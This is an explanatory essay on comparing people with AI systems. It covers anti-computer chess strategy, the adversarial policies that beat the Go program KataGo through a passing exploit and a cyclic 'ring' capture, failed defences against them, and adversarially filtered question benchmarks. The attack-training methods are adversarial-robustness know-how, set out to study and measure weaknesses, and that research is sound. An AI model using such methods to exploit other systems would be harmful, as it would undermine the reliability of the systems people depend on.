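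The match is weak evidence that patient play works better than attacking play against a computer. Patient play scored 75% and attacking play scored nothing, but Kramnik attacked in only one game, and his oversight in the fifth could have happened in any style. Later analysis suggested that Deep Fritz probably could not have forced a win from the position in which Kramnik resigned the sixth game. If he had drawn that game and the last two had still been drawn, he would have won the match.

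Kramnik lost 4–2 to a newer version of Deep Fritz in 2006. He played cautiously in the first five games but lost the second when he overlooked a checkmate in one move. In the last game he needed a win to level the match, so he chose the sharper Sicilian Defence and lost again. Players who are behind take more risks, so games like this one are a poor guide to what attacking play would achieve in a level match.

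Kramnik's preparation also led him to doubt the 1997 result. He went through the Deep Blue games with an ordinary copy of Fritz on a laptop and found that the laptop's moves were as good as Deep Blue's or slightly better. He concluded that Kasparov had been the stronger player and had lost his nerve. Checking individual moves uses much more of the evidence than the final score does, but it doesn't show how well Kasparov would have played in openings that suited him.

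### Players who did worse than their ratings predicted

Detecting an effect of playing style takes many players and many games. In *How (not) to play chess against computers*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) compared 30 contemporary players. He calculated how often each player won by sacrificing material against humans rated within 100 points of them. He then compared this with how far the player's results against computers were above or below what their rating predicted.

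Players who often won by sacrificing did worse against computers. The average grandmaster won this way in about 10% or 11% of games. For Yasser Seirawan, John van der Wiel and Joel Benjamin the figure was 7% to 9%, and all three did considerably better against computers than their ratings predicted. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Alexander Shabalov had figures about twice as high or more, and played at least 200 points below their ratings against computers. A player performing 200 points below their rating would score only 24% against a program they should have scored 50% against.

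Sonas also found that, in the previous five years of human-computer games, computers had done poorly in the King's Indian and Sicilian defences, which have a tactical reputation, and unusually well in the French Defence and the Ruy Lopez, which players regard as positional. This contradicted the usual belief that computers were strong in tactical openings, where calculation matters most, and weak in positional ones, where long-term judgement matters more. If the pattern is real, Kasparov's choice of the Ruy Lopez in 1997 followed advice that was wrong on average, but Sonas warned that there might be too few games to establish the true pattern.

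The finding about sacrifices also has limits. Sonas and Stefan Fischl noticed it while discussing chess on a message board, so the same data may have both suggested the idea and supported it. The article gives no measure of statistical uncertainty. Nobody assigned players to a style, so those who sacrifice less may differ in other ways that help against computers, including practice. Benjamin was the top scorer in three consecutive Harvard Cups, a tournament between grandmasters and programs, and van der Wiel and Seirawan both won Aegon events. Kasparov, by contrast, played some of his most important computer games against IBM's specially built machine.

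### When adapting makes the comparison fairer

If Sonas is right about sacrifices, a player's normal best effort can also misstate the gap between human and machine. An attacking player's rating includes points won with sacrifices that a perfect defender would refute. These are sensible gambles against people, who defend badly under pressure when short of time, but a program calculates the defense and keeps the extra material.

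Normal chess play is already adapted to human opponents. A player who stops making unsound sacrifices against a computer is correcting for that adaptation. This isn't exploit-seeking, because the replacement moves would also hold up against a strong human. Choosing an opening only to take the program out of its book is exploit-seeking, because the same opening would be a poor choice against a well-prepared grandmaster.

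An attacking player might score 24% against a program when playing in their usual style, 50% after giving up unsound sacrifices, and 60% after also adopting a trick opening. The 50% is the best measure of how the player's understanding of chess compares with the program's strength. The 24% is the right forecast if the player plays as usual, and the 60% applies only to this player's games against this version of the program.

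Another way to make play harder for computers is to change the game. Arimaa, created after Deep Blue's victory, can be played with an ordinary chess set but was designed to be hard for search programs. A player takes up to four steps in each turn, which hugely increases the number of possible turns. People did not need to play strangely, because the rules themselves made the game hard for computers. Their lead over programs was real, though the game was designed to give them one, and it lasted longer than the lead chess players had held. In 2015 a program by David Wu beat them as well.

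### One chess program with two ratings

A machine's rating can also depend heavily on whom it plays. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate how good each chess move was without searching ahead. They used positions from 10 million games, with assessments from Stockfish, a leading chess engine. They then entered the network in blitz games, which last only a few minutes, on the free chess site Lichess.

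The largest network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in 174 games against humans. The same network earned 2299, or 596 points less, in a separate run of 228 games, nearly all against other programs. If two players in the same pool were that far apart, the stronger one would be expected to score about 97%.

The version of Stockfish that labelled the network's training data had a Lichess rating of 2713, earned against other programs, which is 182 points below the network's 2895. But when Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included both, that version of Stockfish finished 412 rating points ahead of the network.

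Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible causes but do not test them. One is that people usually resign when they are losing badly, whereas programs play on. This matters because the network sometimes played aimlessly in won positions, where several moves looked close to certain wins. The researchers had partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

The second possibility is that the two rating scales do not match. Humans on Lichess rarely play against programs, so few games connect the two groups' ratings. Similarly, in the noisy rock-paper-scissors example, Rock and Paper never played each other, and their ratings drifted far apart. If this were the whole explanation, we could learn nothing from the 596 points about how the network plays.

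Third, programs may punish the network's tactical mistakes more severely than people do. Strong players who studied its games found that it often sacrificed material and preferred moves that set opponents difficult problems, even when those moves were not objectively best. It lost most of its games against programs that it did lose because of a single tactical blunder. Sonas found a similar pattern among grandmasters with an attacking style. The players who studied the network's games said that professionals now also prepare openings by looking for slightly inferior moves that are hard to answer.

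None of this shows how exploitable the network is. It varied its first five moves so that opponents could not replay a winning game, and Ruoss and colleagues say they cannot rule out weaknesses that extensive repeated play would expose.

Later papers make such ratings easy to misread. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the network's 2895 in the same sentence as ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for the engine Leela Chess Zero. Those two ratings come from a separate list based on slower games between engines, so the difference between them and 2895 is not meaningful. For *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), researchers ran versions of another chess network as bots on Lichess. The bots played only other bots, so their ratings cannot be compared with human ones either.

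### Programs tuned to beat people

Programmers also adapted their programs to human opponents. Sonas describes Gambit Tiger, a version of the commercial program Chess Tiger that its makers tuned to do better against people, even where its moves were not objectively stronger. If computers do badly when all sixteen pawns are on the board, for example, a programmer can lower the program's score for such positions so that it opens the game early.

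The makers of X3D Fritz reportedly tuned it to beat Kasparov in particular. It drew a four-game match with him in November 2003, but Sonas could not say how much such tuning helped. In Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, the rules let IBM's team modify the machine between games, so he was not playing a fixed system.

Engines no longer need help to beat people in an even game. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. Kramnik thinks people had no chance by about 2010. An even match would now be a poor measure of the gap, because the Elo formula turns a score of zero into an infinite rating difference. Players therefore use odds, with the engine starting without one of its pieces.

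Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) reports that four grandmasters won matches at knight odds against the engines Komodo and Komodo Dragon between 2020 and 2022, scoring between 67% and 83%. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Developers have since trained versions of Leela to play with a piece missing. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run these bots, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to them 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds.

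| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | Blitz | Won 9½–4½ |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Rook | Mostly blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Club players and masters in Jerusalem, 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen, for one of the human's knights | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |

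People do much better against an engine when they have more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, at rook odds, Leela performed at about 2909 against the top grandmasters in blitz but only 2321 in the slow games, although the two groups of opponents were very different. It also estimates that to break even in slow games, a player needs a rating of about 2400 at rook odds, the level of an International Master, and about 2600 at knight odds. A slow match in January 2025 fits the knight-odds estimate. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left.

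These results measure how well Leela does against people. With perfect play, the side with an extra rook should always win, so every point the engine scores depends on a human mistake. The Jerusalem winners won by playing accurately, often simplifying into winning endgames. Nobody won a rook-odds game with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that in the queen-for-knight challenge, the engine often steered toward closed positions, where its opponents could not see how to win without giving material back. Masters had once sought such positions against computers, which played them badly. Xiong was the only player to finish with a positive score, 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. He said that earlier practice against Leela's queen-odds bot had helped,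 so his score partly reflects experience with this kind of opponent.

The prizes also influenced the scores. Leela generally allows a draw by repetition when it is far behind. In the queen-for-knight challenge, only a positive score won the prize, so draws were of little use to the players. In Jerusalem, draws also earned a prize, and the weaker players tended to take them while the stronger ones played on. Leela's performance rating there was 2417 against titled players and 2321 overall, so it looked weaker when the results included the weaker opponents.

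## Exploits against superhuman Go programs

Chess masters developed anti-computer play from their own experience, but in Go a computer program found the best-known exploits. Wang and colleagues trained this program, which they call an adversary, to beat KataGo. It won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is far stronger than any human.

### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players call a group dead if it is still on the board but cannot avoid capture.

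A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores one point for each of its stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only its stones enclose. White gets a few extra points for moving second.

Human players usually agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which were written for computers and skip this agreement. This version removes dead stones only from areas that the owner could not lose even by passing on every turn. Elsewhere, dead stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither side. Black can therefore lose the points for a large area by failing to capture a single dead white stone before the game ends.

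### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores the more promising lines. Researchers measure the search's size in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search, and that KataGo overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits. These estimates are rough because they chain together results between different programs, which assumes that Elo differences add up. But the main tests used at least 4,096 visits, which leaves a wide margin for error.

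KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The researchers let the adversary run KataGo's network on any position but gave it no access to the network's weights.

The adversary also needed a different kind of search. An ordinary self-play program assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way it does, which would be a mistake here. On its own simulated turns, the adversary's search follows the move with the highest value of

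V + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average evaluation of the positions already searched beyond that move, and p is the probability that the adversary's network gives the move. N is the number of positions searched from the current one, n is the number searched beyond the move, and α is a constant. Both counts exclude unfinished positions where KataGo is to move. V is higher for moves that have looked good so far, while the rest of the formula is higher for plausible moves that the search has hardly tried.

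On KataGo's simulated turns, the attacker's search draws a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network assigns. It can find a move that would be terrible against a good player but works because KataGo usually gives the wrong reply. This method leaves out KataGo's own search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of these turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits in that search, which is usually impractical.

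The adversary's network started with random weights. It would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo and had little to learn from, so the researchers trained it first against an early, weak version from KataGo's training history. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the final network when that network played without search, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits, requiring a 75% win rate before most increases.

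### Winning by passing

The first successful adversary played mostly in one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo controlled that much larger area, and a human would have considered the scattered stones dead. KataGo, which was playing without search, passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game with the scattered stones still on the board. The adversary scored its corner, but KataGo lost most of the points for its area because of those stones.

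This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move before passing, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points. After passing, it lost by an average of 86 points.

Passing was a real mistake under the rules of these games, even though KataGo would have won under the usual human procedure. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as part of its input and had its optional human-style settings switched off. The result is still weak evidence about KataGo's games against people who agree on dead stones before counting.

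The exploit was also fragile. It stopped working when KataGo used at least 32 visits of search per move, and the researchers could block it by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. But this patch forced KataGo to play in positions where passing is correct because whoever plays first in a shared area loses stones there. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

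### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a second exploit, which has proved much harder to remove. It works as follows:

1. The adversary places a small group in an area that KataGo is likely to control. The group looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join into a ring. The researchers call this a cyclic group.
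3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo often plays elsewhere, because its network evaluates the ring as safe.
4. The adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it, which gains enough points to decide the game.

In one game that the researchers analysed, KataGo had an estimated winning chance above 90% before move 10. The adversary began its small group on move 20 and started the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In these games, KataGo's estimated winning chance typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often one move before the capture.

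David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could travel round and add the same liberties again, making the group appear safer than it is. The researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, a change that broke the ring but left the score, the safety of the groups and the best moves almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring causes the error, though it does not establish that double counting is the mechanism.

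The adversary used 600 visits per move in the main tests, with these results against the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The 72% win rate comes from 36 wins in 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so few users could protect themselves this way. Longer searches did help in some positions. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after 1,600 visits, and it found a winning move in eight of them when given 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

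Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimate went into KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later gave a higher estimate for KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, which reduces the share to about 10%. Training the adversary still took far more computing than a curious player could run at home.

### The novice who beats the adversary

Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is rated about 5,120 with 4,096 visits, so the adversary's rating would be about 5,740. The top human in 2022 was rated 3,845. By these ratings, the best player in the world should beat the adversary about twice in 100,000 games.

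A Go novice on the research team beat the adversarial program by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The researchers also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice level.

The adversary beats KataGo and loses to the novice, but KataGo would beat the novice. This non-transitive cycle marks an exploit. The adversary's 97.3% win rate therefore measures how reliably it can trigger one weakness in KataGo, not its overall strength at Go. The figure is almost no evidence of how KataGo would do against a stronger player who didn't know about the ring.

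The adversary may have been at a disadvantage against people, because its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. Wang and colleagues accept this flaw in their test but doubt that a more accurate model of human opponents would have helped much, because the attacks transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo. By the end of its training, for example, the passing adversary beat the final network almost every time but won only about 22% of games against an earlier, weaker one.

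The ring attack also did poorly against a very early version of KataGo. The researchers think this version survived because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack. This kind of weakness can therefore appear as a program improves.

### A human learns the exploit

Pelrine, an expert player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without computer help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest bot available there at the time. Someone outside the team ran the bot, which was a version of KataGo. With only 15 games, the true win rate could be as low as about 68%, but Pelrine would have had almost no chance playing normally.

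Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it head starts of three, five and then nine stones. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent. With the nine-stone handicap, the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's small group from the start, which made the ring slightly harder to build, but Pelrine still captured it.

These games could make the weakness seem easier to find than it was. Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and the researchers know of nobody who had exploited the ring before their adversary did. It took a large training run to find the attack, which a strong player then learned from the records and carried out. Without those records, Pelrine would probably have done much worse in the same number of games.

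Without further training, the adversary did much worse against other programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both of which are stronger than any human. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so the other programs kept making replies it hadn't planned for. Pelrine, who had learned the general idea and could adapt it, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo and several other leading programs. The adversary's win rates are therefore poor estimates of how vulnerable Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are.

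Even these low win rates are evidence of a flaw. Wang pointed out in an online discussion that someone who won 3.5% of games against the human world number one would rank among the top 250 players in the world, whereas the adversary loses to a weak amateur.

Wang and colleagues note that people on public servers can play the same bot many times and adjust to it. A bot's rating there may therefore already reflect some games in which people were looking for exploits, and the share of such games could grow once a method like Pelrine's becomes public.

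### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 test games against the new network when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. The extra training lowered its win rate against the older KataGo from 97.3% to 55.8%.

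Tseng and colleagues examined this defence over a longer period and tried two others. They wanted a program that would never make a game-losing mistake that an ordinary skilled human would avoid. In a thought experiment that illustrates this standard, an all-knowing observer pauses the game and asks a competent human to choose the next few moves. The program fails if the human, without being told what is coming, would consistently do much better. The researchers also wanted attacks to require a lot of computation to train.

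| Defence | Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on exploit positions | KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on exploit positions | KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on exploit positions | KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final defender | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
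| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final defender | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | New Go program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% comes from a new exploit called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two of its stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack's success rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits, so the 91% applies to a fairly small search, at which Tseng and colleagues still consider KataGo superhuman.

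At 65,536 visits, attackers won 56% of games against the May 2024 network and 27% against the December 2023 one, even though the May network had received more training against ring attacks. The researchers used a different attacker against each network, and the one that faced the May version built a larger, longer ring, so the higher win rate does not mean that the extra training made KataGo worse.

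For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with the KataGo network from the original study and alternated between training a defender and training a new attacker. The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its skill at normal Go. Each defender soon learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but each round then produced a new attacker that used a variation on the ring. A human who knew how to stop one version would almost certainly know how to stop the others, whereas the defenders had to learn to stop each one separately.

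After nine rounds, the attackers had used 18 times as much computing as the defenders. The researchers therefore suggest that finding attacks with less computing would let a program train against many more of them. The final defender was still far stronger than any human, though it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of neural network caused the vulnerability. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They trained one from scratch through self-play, and it reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits.

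The transformer had the same weakness. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. The original adversary, which had never played the transformer, also won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Convolution alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely have to defend a ring. They did not test another training method.

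As training continued, the transformer became stronger at normal Go but also more vulnerable to the original adversary. So did a convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison. Tests of normal playing strength alone would have shown only steady improvement.

The researchers also paid two professionals to play a total of three games against the transformer. It beat Yilun Yang but lost to Ryan Li, who chose the Flying Dagger, a very complicated corner opening that had also troubled early versions of KataGo. The researchers asked Li to avoid that opening in the next game, and the transformer won. Its 2–1 record therefore includes a win against an opponent who had agreed not to exploit a known weakness, which shows how a tester's choices can affect the results of a small sample.

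Pelrine also reproduced attacks on the defended programs, with varying difficulty. One ring attack on the December 2023 KataGo took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, while another succeeded on the third attempt at 4,096. The gift attack worked when KataGo used a single visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The ring attack on the transformer was the easiest, even at 65,536 visits. These counts are more informative than a list of wins because they show that the defences made some exploits much harder for a human to carry out.

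### Using an adversary to estimate exploitability

An attacker's win rate can be turned into a lower bound on a program's exploitability. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the players share the colours equally, the value of the game is 0. An attacker with win rate w then shows that exploitability is at least

w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

The 97.3% win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability of about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, and the 72% win rate gives 0.44. The 42% win rate gives −0.16, which is useless as a bound because exploitability cannot be negative. It is still good evidence of a flaw, but only because the attacker does so poorly against other opponents that it should hardly ever win.

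The true exploitability may be well above these bounds. The ring adversary lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those losses it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. In all five positions, it found the right move when its search modelled enough of KataGo's search. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

The nine-round defence shows that a failed attack can make a program look safer than it is. At 4,096 visits, the last attacker in the series won 59% of games against the defender. The separately trained attacker won only 4% at 4,096 visits, though it had won 81% at 512, and its training had stopped making progress. Tested against that attacker alone, the defender would have looked fairly safe with a larger search.

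Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure how much computing it takes to train a successful attacker. An attacker that wins half its games never needs more than the defender's own training took, because an exact copy of the defender would win half. The attacker that won 81% of its games used about 5% of the computing that went into the defender. The attack on the transformer looks less impressive by this measure. Including the training of the original adversary it started from, it used more than four times as much computing as the transformer's training, although the additional training against the transformer used less.

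Timbers and colleagues had developed a similar method, called approximate best response. It also trains an attacker against a fixed program, uses that program's network to predict its replies and gradually increases the program's search. Their attacker won 90% of games against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

The attacks differ mainly in their targets. Nobody outside DeepMind could test this copy of AlphaZero, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with other programs. Their estimates ranged from about the level of the top 300 human players to slightly better than any human. KataGo at ten million visits is far above that range. Wang and colleagues also started with earlier versions of KataGo and found the ring by blocking the passing exploit and then looking for another. The 65% and 72% figures don't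 show which program is more exploitable, because the programs, search budgets and attackers all differ.

Both methods take a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts them with MADRID, a faster method that searches for situations in which a program plays badly instead of training an attacker. This can reveal blind spots, but they matter less if an opponent cannot bring those situations about. Wang and colleagues built one such position by hand, and it looks unlike anything from a real game. Black could always win from it with a simple strategy, but when KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the games as Black.

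### KataGo against the world's top player in 2026

In July 2026, KataGo played a three-game match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin started each game with two stones on the board, a lead worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

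Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, since two wins in three are compatible with a true win rate from about 10% to 99%. Still, the match suggests that the best human needs about a two-stone head start to compete with KataGo under these time limits.

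In the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, the opening with which Li had beaten the transformer, but for a different reason. The opening settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to make up the 17 points. Protecting a lead this way would also make sense against a stronger human, so it was closer to a normal best effort than to an exploit. Wu had already added many variations of the opening to KataGo's training by hand.

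Shin received two handicap stones from KataGo, while Pelrine gave a version of KataGo nine and still won. The versions and playing conditions differed, so the eleven-stone difference doesn't measure exactly how much the exploit helped. Pelrine's win with the exploit is not evidence that he is a better Go player than Shin.

Shin's wins came from careful play with a head start, so the match does not show whether the 2026 version of KataGo can still lose to a ring attack. The most recent version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and their 56% win rate applies only to that version and search budget. Testing whether later training has fixed the weakness would require training a new attacker against the current network.

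## Test questions chosen because an AI gets them wrong

Pelrine and Shin each chose how to play against KataGo, whereas people who take the same exam as an AI system just try to answer the questions they are given. The search for exploits can still affect the comparison through the choice of questions. If examiners keep questions because an AI system got them wrong, they fill the exam with that system's weak spots, which skews the comparison even if every human makes a normal best effort.

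Examiners find questions that an AI gets wrong in two ways. One is model-in-the-loop writing, in which people write new questions while watching a model try to answer them. Sung, Gor and colleagues built a tool that let trivia experts do this for *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024). As a writer typed, the tool displayed the models' answers and highlighted the words that most influenced those answers. A writer who saw a correct answer could reword the question and try again. The ring attack in Go came from a similar search against a fixed program, except that a computer proposed the moves.

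In adversarial filtering, researchers take an existing set of questions and remove those that are easy for a chosen model. A common method, AFLite, uses the model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. If most of the classifiers can predict a question's answer from its numbers, the researchers remove the question. They repeat this until a round removes few questions.

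### How selection changes the scores

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and people answer 850 correctly, so the model leads by five percentage points. The model always fails 50 of the questions, perhaps because it lacks some skill. It fails each of the other 950 one time in 19 by chance, which adds 50 failures on average.

Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and people answer 85% correctly. An examiner who wants a harder test then keeps only the 100 questions that the model failed. The model scores 0% on these by construction, while people still score 85% if their errors are unrelated to the model's. The model's five-point lead has become an 85-point deficit, although neither the model's ability nor people's ability has changed.

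Running the model again removes part of this effect. It fails the same 50 questions as before, but it should answer 18 in 19 of the others:

50 × 18/19 ≈ 47

The model therefore scores about 47% on the fresh run. This is still far below its original 90% because the questions it always fails make up half of this test, compared with a twentieth of the original. The 50 permanent failures are a real weakness, but the selection makes them look much more common than they are.

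Examiners can also choose questions because people get them right, which raises the human score instead of lowering the model's. The table compares the results of several selection rules on the same 1,000 questions.

| Questions kept | Number | Human score | Model's original score | Model's score on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Those the model failed | 100 | 85% | 0% | 47% |
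| Those people solved | 850 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Those people solved and the model failed | 85 | 100% | 0% | 47% |

The human scores of 100% would also fall in a fresh test if some of the people's correct answers were lucky.

An examiner can remove most of the chance failures by testing the model twice and keeping only the questions it fails both times. In the example, this leaves about 53 questions, including the 50 permanent failures. The examiner would then have a fairly clean list of the model's weaknesses. But the model would score only about 5% on a third run, so the list would be an even worse guide to how it compares with people on the original 1,000 questions.

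### The model that does the selecting

Different models fail different questions, so the result depends on which model an examiner uses to select the questions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets with each of 18 language models. The task in two datasets was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two were multiple-choice tests of common sense.

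Filtering with a stronger model generally made the questions harder for every model. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on one of the sentence datasets. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

The ranking of the models also depended on which model was used to select the questions. Some of this is probably noise, since a few questions can move a model several places when nearly all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. But noise does not explain the extra penalty for the selecting model. Almost every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, when the researchers filtered the questions with the same pretrained model, and none rose.

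Phang and colleagues trained the models that took the test separately from the copies that filtered the questions, but this penalty remained, apparently because both versions shared weaknesses from their common starting point. A company's new model might likewise be penalized on questions filtered with an older one if both come from the same base.

Questions that people write to fool a model seem to have a similar effect, though the evidence is thinner. In two rounds of a dataset called ANLI, people wrote questions to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. A separately trained RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on those questions, while most other models scored near chance. Guessing would not produce such a low score, so RoBERTa-Large must have been making systematic mistakes that the writers had found. But only two of the 18 models had been targets, which is too few to establish a general rule.

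Filtering may also lower human accuracy. Five people had labelled each question in the sentence datasets, and the official answer was the one that at least three of them chose. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left a larger share of questions on which the five had disagreed. When only three of the five agree, a randomly chosen labeller matches the official answer 60% of the time. The worked example assumed that people would still score 85% after selection, but they might not on questions like these. Some of these questions may be hard, while others are ambiguous or have the wrong official answer, and a simple accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them.

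### Checking whether people really do better

AdvScore, which Sung and colleagues developed, rates a question by how well it separates human from model ability. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. A test-taker with skill β answers a question of difficulty θ correctly with probability

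p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with a question in place of the opponent. The number γ sets how steeply the probability rises with skill.

The researchers take the average skill of the above-average humans and the average skill of the above-average models. They calculate p for each and subtract the model's probability from the human's to get a margin, μ. The question's score is then

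AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

Here κ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for questions that distinguish well between skill levels. The discount δ is larger when the most skilled humans differ more in their estimated chances of answering correctly, which may mean the question is ambiguous.

Suppose the human's skill is 1, the model's is 0 and the question's difficulty is 0.5. With γ = 2, the human has a 73% chance of answering correctly and the model has a 27% chance, a margin of 0.46. An ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?" has two reasonable answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi. Skill helps little on such a question, so γ might be only 0.2. The chances then become 52% and 48%, which nearly eliminates the margin even before the discount is applied.

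Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four datasets that people had designed to be hard for models. Their own dataset, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and an older trivia set called TrickMe scored 0.13. FM2 scored −0.07 and Bamboogle scored −0.21, where a negative score means that the models did better than the people. TrickMe scored highest of the four when the comparison used only models from 2020, but its score fell sharply when newer models were included, and by 2024 it was below AdvQA's. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since the 2022 models were included. So a dataset's adversarial design is poor evidence that people still outperform models on it.

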